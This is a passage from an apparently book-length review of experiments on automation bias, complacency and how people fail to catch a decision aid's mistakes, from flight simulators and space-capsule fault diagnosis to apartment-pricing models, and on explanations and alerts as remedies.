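A student who obeys a wrong directive may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and judged the aid more believable. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three written exercises that gave students both pieces of information at once, so they did not have to search for either.

In one exercise, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times. The stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied, as did whether an airport was near or far away. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so a group with no preference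 would average zero.

The average score in the airliner exercise was 0.01. Most students went with whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they split about evenly. Exercises about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. But the most common scores in the airliner exercise were +0.33 and −0.33, which means that many students followed one source in about 12 of the 18 choices and the other in 6. No personality trait predicted these leanings in all three exercises.

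Skitka concluded that people commit commission errors because they don't look at the evidence, since they weigh it sensibly once they have it. The car and reactor exercises suggest another contributing cause. In each, one source indicated that students should act (stop the car, shut down the reactor) and the other that they should carry on. Students leaned towards whichever source indicated action. With the reactor, their average was 0.36 (towards the computer) when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 (towards the gauges) when the gauges indicated one. In the flight task, the aid's directives called for a button press, while the instruments usually implied that no press was needed. Some students may have obeyed the aid because pressing a button felt safer than doing nothing.

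The exercises also couldn't show what students in the flight task had looked at. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded this directly. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When the system developed a fault, an automated aid diagnosed it for 42 of them, and the other 14 worked alone. Each instrument reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the log showed which readings each person had opened. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses.

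After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 participants with an aid accepted it. The fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 participants without an aid diagnosed it correctly. Seven of the participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the necessary readings, as Skitka's account predicts. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

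Participants who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who accepted it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, which suggests that they looked at the readings without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to cases in which people fail to notice an object they are looking at.

A second experiment, with 88 engineering students, tested the idea by stopping the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the readings had been. Eleven accepted it, six of whom had not opened everything they needed. Of the five who had, four could not report the readings correctly, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been far below normal. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted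 the aid and followed it anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

Five people are too few to show how common this failure is, and their answers allow another interpretation. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember the reading as one that fits it, even if she saw the real value a minute earlier. The timing data from the first experiment make inattention more likely, though someone who notices nothing odd would also have no reason to linger. Under either interpretation, deliberate discounting was rare. Similarly, a record that someone opened the link under a search summary is weak evidence that she compared the page with the summary.

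### Complacency and divided attention

Omission errors show the problem of attention more clearly, because there is no directive for a person to check. In the classic demonstration, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people without pilot training tracked a target, managed fuel and supervised an automated system that was supposed to detect and correct engine faults. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied.

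Participants did badly when their automation's reliability was constant, while changing reliability seems to have kept the others monitoring it. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the engines, and they detected failures well whether reliability was constant or changing. Complacency in this sense mostly reflects how people divide their attention between tasks. It needn't involve laziness, and shifting attention away from a system that usually works may be sensible if the other tasks are demanding.

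Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made the test harder by having the automation fail only once in a session. Most people caught the failure when monitoring the engines was their only task. When they also had to do a tracking task and manage fuel, only about half caught it, and more people missed a failure late in the session than one near the start.

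*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, joins these findings to the work on automation bias in a single model. It runs as follows:

1. A person has some tendency to lean on a particular system. This tendency depends on her attitude to technology and on the system's reliability and consistency.
2. The situation determines whether the tendency affects her behaviour. It matters most when several tasks compete for her attention, and it can also depend on her state, such as fatigue.
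3. She shifts attention away from the underlying information. She may stop opening it, or keep opening it and take in less.
4. Her picture of what is happening becomes less accurate. As long as the automation is right, she suffers no harm and saves effort, which encourages her to shift still more attention next time.
5. When the automation fails, she may miss a problem or follow a wrong directive. If she notices the failure, her trust drops and she starts to pay attention again.

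The model explains how someone can become worse at catching failures without any change in her performance. As long as the recommendations are correct, her accuracy stays high, and an observer who counts only outcomes sees nothing wrong. The model also predicts that errors will depend on recent experience and on competing tasks, which can be tested. Its weakness is that it can fit almost any pattern of results afterwards, because personal, situational and technical causes all interact and it doesn't specify how strong each influence should be.

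The review attributes omission and commission errors to the same shift in attention, but they are not equally common. Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong directives (commission errors) and missed 41% of the unannounced events (omission errors). Wickens and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice in a process-control simulation, at the first failure after a run of correct advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which reduced it slightly and slowed people down.

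A likely reason is that people stop looking for an answer when they are given a wrong diagnosis, but know they have to find one themselves when advice is missing. They first have to notice that it is missing. A chatbot user who gets no warning about bromide can't tell, and neither could Skitka's students when the aid gave no alert, unless they looked at the instruments.

### Whether training helps

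The 2010 review states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that the bias affects teams as well as individuals. Skitka's second experiment tested both claims. It put 144 students through four trials of the flight task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems.

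The students received one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could verify the aid's directives against the instruments, and a second group learned that they must do so. A third group was also told to verify every directive, and learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half of the students in each group, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen beside every directive.

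Neither the second crew member nor the on-screen prompt affected either kind of error. Training affected only commission errors. Students taught about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those told they could verify and 3.31 for those told they had to. The journal version by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the same pattern.

A short explanation removed about a third of the commission errors, but the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Training may work by making people remember to check the instruments when they see a directive. That would explain why it didn't help with unannounced events, which people can catch only by watching the instruments throughout the trial. The "Verify" prompt failed, which shows that a reminder alone isn't enough, at least when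 it appears beside every directive, right or wrong.

Experiencing an aid's failures may teach people more than being told about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people work with the life-support simulation. Half encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the other half were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had encountered failures later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis. About a fifth of all participants still accepted a wrong diagnosis in the final test, and the groups were too small to establish whether the training had reduced such errors.

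Manzey and colleagues provide better evidence in their second experiment. Half of the 88 participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all 88 received one at the end. Nine of the 44 who had not received an early wrong diagnosis accepted the final one (20.4%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%). In the groups that worked through four blocks, participants who had received an early wrong diagnosis later opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest. Despite the extra checking, they did not take significantly longer to decide.

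Their trust fell sharply after the early failure, as people's trust in a recommender often does after a visible error. It recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything even after their distrust had faded, at least within a session of about two hours.

The review's claim is true in the narrow sense that none of these measures eliminated the errors, but this does not show that training is useless. The reduction from nine people to two is large, although the numbers are small. The earlier and later failures were of the same kind, and the experiment did not test whether people could recognise an unfamiliar type of failure weeks later.

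### A robot in a fire alarm

A staged emergency at the Georgia Institute of Technology gives reason not to expect too much from experience. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had volunteers follow a guide robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot went into the wrong room first. While the volunteers were in the meeting room, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit they had not used. They could go that way or leave the way they had come in.

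All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost minutes earlier. In further small trials, the researchers made the robot's faults more obvious. Even when it directed people to a dark room with no visible exit, most did not leave by the door they knew.

The volunteers already knew of a working exit, since they had just walked in through it. Differences between the experiments may explain why their behaviour does not fit the finding that a single failure makes people check. Manzey's participants knew which readings to open and had been told to verify every diagnosis. The volunteers heard an alarm, saw smoke in the corridor and had no instructions about checking the robot. The robot's earlier fault had also occurred on a routine errand, and they may have assumed that a machine labelled as an emergency guide would be competent in an emergency.

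The experiment is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it first seems. In the main trials, the robot pointed towards a real exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake. Some volunteers may also have guessed that the fire was staged and done what they thought the researchers wanted. The dark-room trials avoid the problem of the real exit, but only a few people took part. The study does establish that seeing a recommender fail doesn't reliably stop people from following it a few minutes later.

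### From students in simulators to lay users

Most participants in these experiments were students, and Skitka's had no flight training beyond the instructions they received, so in that respect they resemble lay users. Professional skill doesn't seem to change the basic pattern, since the 2010 review found complacency and automation bias in experts too. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. These pilots made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was right and fewer when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that its advice didn't fit.

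Simulator experiments are good at establishing causes. Skitka gave two groups the same events and changed only whether they had an aid, so the aid must have caused the extra missed events. Manzey logged which readings participants opened and so found a failure that counting correct answers could not have shown. The experimenters also knew for certain which recommendations were wrong, which is seldom the case when someone asks a chatbot a health question.

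The error rates in these experiments don't apply to everyday use. Skitka's students met 12 failures in 100 events, far more than users would tolerate from many everyday systems. They also had to keep a target centred while watching for everything else, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can usually give the answer her whole attention. The second experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggests that this would make her much better at catching mistakes, if she had something to compare the answer with.

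The simulators made that condition easy to meet. Participants had instruments that were always correct, and they had practised reading them. Manzey's engineering students had passed a test on how to identify every fault. A lay user has to find a source, decide whether to believe it and understand it, and can fail at any of these steps even when paying attention. The experiments therefore isolate one cause of missed mistakes, inattention to available evidence, and we can learn little from them about people who have no evidence to check. Participants, who received course credit or a flat payment, also had less to lose than a patient does.

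### Why rarer failures should be harder to catch

Many everyday recommenders fail less often than Skitka's aid, and there are several reasons to expect people to catch a smaller share of their failures. One applies even to a perfectly attentive person. Suppose that she has to judge each answer by how plausible it looks, and that her sensitivity, the d′ of signal detection theory, is 2. That is slightly better than Ruth managed with the hotel reviews. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally costly, the threshold that minimises her errors depends on p, the share of answers that are wrong. At that threshold, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

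share of wrong answers caught = Φ(d′/2 − ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′)

When half of the answers are wrong, the user catches 84% of the errors. She catches 35% when 6% of answers are wrong, and only about 10% when 1% are wrong. She is equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones in all three cases. But when errors are rare, most answers that look odd are right, so she does best to accept most of them.

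High stakes can reverse this. If accepting a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as rejecting a right one, then at an error rate of 1% and with her best threshold, she again catches 84% of the wrong answers, but she also rejects about 16% of the right ones. A reliable instrument is a better remedy because it raises d′. Someone who can look up the correct figure can catch errors without rejecting good advice.

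When failures are rare, people also get less of the experience that protected Manzey's participants. With an error rate of 6%, a user has about a 71% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer in her first 20. With an error rate of 1%, the chance is about 18%. She learns from a wrong answer only if she notices it, and every correct answer rewards her for not checking. The attentional model predicts that she will give less and less attention to the checks she still makes.

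Direct evidence for this decline is weaker than the argument for it. Molloy and Parasuraman showed that people often miss a single failure, but not that they would have missed a smaller share of failures if there had been more of them. Manzey and colleagues varied the number of correct diagnoses before the final failure and found no significant difference between 5 and 20. Among participants with no earlier experience of failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and 3 of 22 did so after 20, the opposite of what the model predicts. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence against the model. As Manzey and colleagues point out, such effects normally build up over months or years of use, and the longest sessions in this second experiment had four half-hour blocks.

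## Pricing experiments: how lay users respond to a model's large mistakes

Someone who looks up an apartment's value on a property website can check it only against a rough idea of what homes cost and what a normal one looks like, whereas the people in the simulators had accurate instruments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran four experiments, published in final form in 2021, to test how much that rough knowledge helps. They recruited 3,800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. The participants priced apartments, and most participants had help from a statistical model.

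The model was a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. It is much simpler than today's recommenders, but about half of the people who used it saw only the prices it predicted and couldn't know how it worked. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so readers can tell the planned comparisons from later ones.

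### The same prices, presented in four ways

Some participants used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others used a model with eight features that also included bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Within each version, some people saw the coefficients, which are the dollar amounts by which the formula multiplies each feature, and others saw only the final price. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model.

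The researchers built the models to be almost equally accurate. For nearly all the apartments they chose, both models gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000. If one group did better than another, the cause had to be how the model looked on the screen.

Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, so people with the two-feature model knew six features that it didn't include. Decision researchers call this the broken-leg problem. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

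In the first experiment, 1,250 people began with ten training apartments. For each apartment, those with a model saw its estimate of the price, gave their own, and then learned the actual sale price. Twelve more apartments followed, without feedback. The first ten were ordinary. The eleventh was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms in 750 square feet, and the twelfth was an invented one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. These two always came last because people trust a model less after they see it make a mistake, which would have affected their answers on the ordinary apartments.

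### Why the model overprices the odd apartments

The two-feature formula is

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For the invented apartment, the formula adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and $726,000 for the floor area, then subtracts $260,000. The result is $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The two extra bathrooms therefore raise the price by $700,000, although they add no floor area and take space from the other rooms.

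A coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom works reasonably well for most apartments, probably because those with more bathrooms also tend to be better in ways that floor area doesn't capture. It doesn't work for a cramped one-bedroom apartment. One training apartment with one bedroom, one bathroom and 750 square feet sold for $849,000, and the formula gave $840,000. The eleventh test apartment had the same floor area and a second bathroom. It sold for $649,000, but the formula gave $1,190,000, which is 83% too high. These two sales make $350,000 hard to believe for a bathroom in an apartment of that size, though they can't establish what one is worth.

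Nobody ever sold the twelfth apartment, so it has no true price. The researchers were confident that the model overpriced it, and the eleventh apartment is good evidence that they were right.

The formula made an equally large mistake, in dollars, on one of the ordinary apartments, estimating $1.97 million for a three-bedroom home that sold for $2.53 million. The $560,000 error is a smaller share of the price (22%), but participants had almost no chance of catching it because none of the features on the screen indicated a problem. They had a fair chance of catching the mistakes on the odd apartments.

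### Experiments 1 and 2: help on ordinary apartments, harm on an odd one

On the ten ordinary apartments, people without a model missed the true price by $331,000 on average, while the four groups with a model missed by between $232,000 and $248,000. The model's rounded prices, which these groups saw, were off by about $165,000 on average, calculated from the published list of apartments. Using the model reduced people's error by more than a quarter, but copying its prices would have reduced it by about half.

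This pattern reversed on the eleventh apartment. People with a model came closer to the true price than the model did, but not as close as people who had never seen the model. On the twelfth, too, all the groups with a model gave higher prices than the group without one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect anchoring, the tendency of a number that people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it.

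The researchers had expected visible coefficients to help people catch these mistakes, because anyone who saw that the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom could notice that this makes no sense for a tiny apartment. People who saw the two coefficients understood the model best. Their guesses of its predictions were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups.

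They didn't use this understanding to correct the model. On the twelfth apartment, the four groups' average price estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to the model's estimate of $1.5 million. On the eleventh apartment, they also ended up further from the true price.

One result for the eleventh apartment seems to conflict with this, because the distance between people's prices and the model's did not differ significantly between the groups. That measure ignores direction, so a price $200,000 above the model's counted the same as one $200,000 below it. The fourth experiment instead used a measure that keeps the direction.

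Most Americans are unfamiliar with New York prices, which might have made participants hesitate to overrule the model. The second experiment therefore repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, close to typical American levels. The main results were the same.

People's stated confidence in the model was a poor predictor of how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people shown a model with two visible coefficients rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people shown one with eight hidden coefficients, but they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

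### Experiment 3: pricing every apartment first

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model. They then saw each apartment again, along with their first price and the model's, and gave a final price. The researchers used these prices to calculate weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first price to the model's price that a person moves.

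This time, people had already made their own estimates, and those who saw coefficients corrected the model's mistakes on the odd apartments about as well as those who didn't. On the ordinary apartments, people who saw coefficients followed the model slightly more, with an average weight of advice of 0.64, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 in the two groups with hidden coefficients. The planned comparison between two visible coefficients and eight hidden ones showed no significant difference, but the overall effect of showing coefficients was significant.

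The first estimate may not be the cause of this, because other parts of the experiment had changed too. Participants trained on three apartments instead of ten, did not see the model during training, and no longer had to guess the model's estimate. Participants were not randomly assigned to price first or not, so comparing this experiment with the earlier ones gives weaker evidence than the comparisons within each experiment.

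The researchers collected all the first estimates before showing anyone the model because of what happened in a small pilot. In the pilot, people priced an apartment, saw the model's price, revised their own and moved on to the next. Those who saw a model with two visible coefficients soon gave first estimates closer to the model's prices, before they had seen those prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the formula and were applying it. This often helps, but a person's own estimate then contains the model's mistake and can't be used to detect it. Someone who has browsed a property website's valuations for months may have the same problem.

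### Experiment 4: an alert to the unusual rooms

The fourth experiment tested a warning message as a remedy. Its 800 participants used the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and did not have to guess its predictions. They priced the 726-square-foot apartment from before and a stranger one that had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, with an ordinary apartment in between. Half of the participants saw a red message above each odd apartment about its "unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request on a second line to take this into account.

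The table gives the average prices. The "error removed" columns show how far people closed the gap between the model's rounded price and a rough benchmark. Neither apartment has a true price, so the benchmark is the formula's price for the same apartment with one bathroom ($816,000 and $440,000).

| Group | 726 sq ft | Error removed | 350 sq ft | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's price | $1.5m | – | $1.1m | – |
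| Coefficients visible, no alert | $1.43m | 10% | $1.03m | 11% |
| Coefficients hidden, no alert | $1.32m | 26% | $0.92m | 27% |
| Coefficients visible, alert | $1.27m | 34% | $0.89m | 32% |
| Coefficients hidden, alert | $1.27m | 34% | $0.84m | 39% |

Without the alert, visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model. With the alert, visible coefficients no longer made a significant difference for either apartment. The alert also improved correction overall.

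Most of the improvement came from people who could see the coefficients. The alert lowered their average prices by $160,000 and $140,000, compared with $50,000 and $80,000 for people who couldn't see them. Users of commercial recommenders rarely see a formula, so the smaller reductions are probably a better guide to how an alert would affect them. Even with the alert, average prices stayed at least $400,000 above the yardstick. People noticed that something was wrong but were still strongly influenced by a number that was nearly twice what it should have been, or more.

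The alert worked better than Skitka's "Verify" prompt, perhaps because it appeared only when the model was wrong and told people what to look at, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

The test conditions also strongly favoured the alert. It never appeared on an apartment that the model had priced correctly, so nobody knows how many good prices people would have rejected after a false alarm. Some participants may have lowered their price just because a message asked them to consider something. A company would also need a way to detect unusual cases, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model for this. That is easy enough when a table of numbers lists three bathrooms and one bedroom, but much harder when someone asks a chatbot about table salt. An alert for unusual cases would also have missed the $560,000 error on the three-bedroom home, because that home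 was ordinary.

### Overload, anchoring or a convincing reason

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm from showing people the model's coefficients mainly to information overload and partly to anchoring. They suggest that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment, so they overlook its strange layout.

Anchoring could have added to this in the first two experiments, because participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they set their final price. People who could see the formula had guessed a high figure for the odd apartments, because they could work out what it would give. People who couldn't see it had guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first price instead of their guess of the model's prediction.

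The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and showing the coefficients still did harm, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. The alert's success is consistent with information overload, since a message that directs attention to the layout should help most when people are distracted from it.

But nobody recorded where participants looked in these experiments, whereas Manzey and colleagues did so with their hidden instrument readings. The results would also fit if people found the line showing three bathrooms at $350,000 each a convincing reason for the price. The alert would then have worked by giving them a reason to doubt it.

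The results for the number of features are also hard to explain with the overload account. If numbers on the screen are the problem, people should do worse with eight coefficients than with two. They did slightly worse on ordinary apartments, where those who saw eight coefficients made the largest errors and were worst at guessing the model's predictions. But the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on how well people corrected the model's predictions for the odd apartments. Anchoring might have hidden such an effect in the first two experiments, because people with two coefficients had the higher guesses in view. The fourth experiment could have settled this, but it used only the two-feature model.

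All the odd apartments had too many bathrooms for their size, and the model overpriced every one of them. Participants received between $1.00 and $2.50, whatever prices they gave. The experiments are good evidence that showing how a recommender works can make its large mistakes harder to catch. They do not show how often this happens with other models or tasks, or when users have something to lose. At least one later study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), also found that explanations did not help people override wrong advice.

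### Why distant advice looks suspect

A person who prices an apartment before seeing the model's price has something to compare it with. If she thinks the apartment is worth $800,000 and the model gives $1.5 million, at least one of them is badly wrong. How much she should suspect the model depends on how good her own estimates are.

Suppose that a model's errors usually have a standard deviation of $200,000, but that one price in 50 is a gross error, drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of $800,000. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular price is a gross error:

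odds after seeing the gap = odds before × (chance of such a gap if the price is a gross error ÷ chance of such a gap if it is not)

In this example, all errors are independent and normally distributed. If an estate agent's own errors have a standard deviation of $100,000, a $700,000 gap between her estimate and the model's is about 26 times as likely when the model has made a gross error as when it has not. Seeing that gap raises the probability of a gross error from 2% to 34%, so she has good reason to be suspicious. For a newcomer to the city whose errors have a standard deviation of $300,000, the same gap is only twice as likely under a gross error. The probability rises only from 2% to 4%, so he has mostly learned that his own guess was poor.

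Before the advice came from AI, psychologists studied how people handle such gaps. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people generally give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, possibly because they know the reasons for their own opinion but usually not for the adviser's. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion, and that more knowledgeable people discounted it more. Taking advice still made their estimates more accurate, though less so than it could have.

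The habit of discounting a model's price when it is far from one's own guess helps protect the estate agent against large mistakes. But it makes the newcomer less accurate, because he most needs the model's advice when his guess is far from it. If the model is working normally, he should move about 70% of the way towards its price, however large the gap is.

The third pricing experiment shows a mild form of this loss. People improved their estimates by using the model's advice but gave up part of the benefit by giving it too little weight. Their average weights of advice were between 0.55 and 0.64. The best weight would have been about 0.8 if people's errors and the model's were independent and as large as in the first experiment.

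A large gap is therefore a better reason to check a recommendation than to ignore it. Neither the agent nor the newcomer can tell from the gap alone which estimate is wrong, but the agent now has roughly a one in three chance of catching a large error if she looks up a few recent sales. The check may be well worth ten minutes when the error could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

If, as Yaniv and Kleinberger propose, people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, showing them a formula should make them discount it less, whether or not the advice is good. That would explain why people who saw the formula gave good prices more weight in the third experiment and corrected bad ones less in the others. It wouldn't explain why they didn't also correct bad prices less in the third experiment, unless making their own estimate first protected them.

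### After a visible mistake

After catching a large mistake, a person has to decide what to do with the recommender's next answer. The first three pricing experiments can't show how people make this decision, because the odd apartments came last and participants never learned those apartments' true prices.

In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Participants also lost confidence faster in a model than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. In the third pricing experiment, by contrast, people gave the same weight to prices labelled as coming from a "human expert" as to the model's. They had received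 no feedback on either, so they had not seen the model make mistakes.

How easy a mistake looks to avoid also affects trust. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid. When the aid had failed on easy cases, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where they needed it most. This is a problem for lay users, because the mistakes they can spot are mostly ones that look easy to avoid. A person who sees that $1.5 million is an absurd price for a tiny apartment with three bathrooms may conclude that the model can't price apartments, even though it prices ordinary ones better than she does.

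In the first pricing experiment, the average error on an ordinary apartment was about $94,000 higher without a model than with one. Even if giving up the model saved a person the whole $541,000 error on an apartment like the eleventh, her average error would still be higher unless more than about 15% of apartments were that odd. She would do much better to keep using the model and distrust it only on apartments with strange layouts.

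Telling people why a recommender makes mistakes might help them detect large ones. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with an automated detector's help. After seeing it make errors, students distrusted even a reliable detector, unless they had been told why it might err. But the explanation raised trust and reliance even when this was unwarranted, so it changed how often people followed the detector without necessarily helping them recognise its errors. An explanation that names the cases to watch, such as small apartments with several bathrooms, might do better, but these studies did not test one.

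Manzey's participants, by contrast, kept using their aid after an early wrong diagnosis, but they could check its diagnoses against readings. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants choose between the model and a person, and those who chose the model could not verify its forecasts. People may abandon a recommender after a visible mistake partly because they lack a practical way to check it. All of this work predates chatbots, whose users see many more kinds of answers and may not treat a failure on one kind as evidence about another.

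### Cases unlike the training data

Researchers call a case out of distribution when it differs from the data used to train the model. The apartment with three bathrooms is an extreme example, and anyone who looked could see that it was odd. Many other out-of-distribution cases look normal to users, who do not know what the training data contained.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, deliberately created such cases. Two tasks, each with its own set of criminal records, were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A third was to identify a person's profession from a short online biography. They trained simple classifiers only on defendants older than about 25 and on biographies of at least 281 characters, then tested them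 on younger defendants and shorter biographies as well. In each task, 1,296 online workers judged ten cases from the range the classifier was trained on and ten from outside it, some with the classifier's help and others without.

| Task | People alone, like training data | Classifier, like training data | People alone, unlike training data | Classifier, unlike training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
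| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Liu and colleagues hoped that people would make up for the classifier's weakness on unfamiliar cases. The gap between the classifier's accuracy and that of the people it assisted was smaller on these cases than on familiar ones, but people did not significantly outperform the classifier in any condition. Much of the gap's narrowing came from the classifier's lower accuracy on unfamiliar cases.

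In the two crime tasks, people agreed with the classifier's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. With biographies, they agreed with wrong predictions no less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. The lower agreement in the crime tasks may partly reflect successful detection, but Liu and colleagues counted agreement even among people who never saw the classifier's prediction. Some of the difference may therefore arise because the classifier's mistakes about young defendants were less like the mistakes people make on their own.

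*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports a more worrying result from Chiang and Yin, who found that people relied on a model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. This may be because unfamiliar cases also make people less sure of themselves, as Yaniv's less knowledgeable participants gave advice more weight.

These experiments used simple classifiers, and their accuracy figures do not carry over to current systems, but the difficulty of spotting mistakes is more general. People corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment because they know what apartments are like, whereas nothing about a 22-year-old defendant looks unusual to them. A program could compare each case with the training data and flag the unusual ones, so alerts might be most valuable where people see nothing odd. But users would still need a way to find a better answer.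 On the pretrial cases that such an alert would have flagged, people working alone were right 55.9% of the time and the classifier 55.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

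## Randomized trials of what is shown with a recommendation

Besides an alert, designers can show the reasons for a recommendation, a confidence score, the system's track record, a link to a source, or a hedge such as "I'm not sure". Randomized trials assign people to different versions by chance, so researchers can attribute differences between the groups to the display. A good display leads people to reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones.

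*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Omar, the hotel-review judge, fits this pattern. The recommender's help raised his accuracy from 60% to 75%, but the recommender alone was 80% accurate. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to the pooled result.

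Human-AI combinations tended to outperform both the people and the AI alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are probably also good at recognizing which advice to reject. The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested classifiers rather than chatbots. The explanations they used also varied widely, and only some could help a person catch an error.

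### Explanations that persuade and explanations that people can check

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment from Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), the best-known test of explanations. Participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, or answered law school admission questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. This left plenty of room for the two together to be more accurate than either alone. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation.

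People were more accurate with the AI's help, but explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they lowered the threshold for accepting advice without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

An explanation for a wrong answer can easily be convincing because everything in it may be true. Suppose a classifier labels a mixed book review negative and highlights the words "slow" and "predictable", which the reviewer did write. A user has to read the rest of the review to discover that the reviewer loved the book anyway, which means doing the whole task herself.

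Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for a task in which the AI's answer would be easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), 731 people took part in five studies, most of which involved finding the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but it is quick to check whether a highlighted route runs into a wall. When the maze was hard, explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. When it was easy, people could solve it about as quickly as they could check the route, and explanations helped little. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to use or a right answer paid more.

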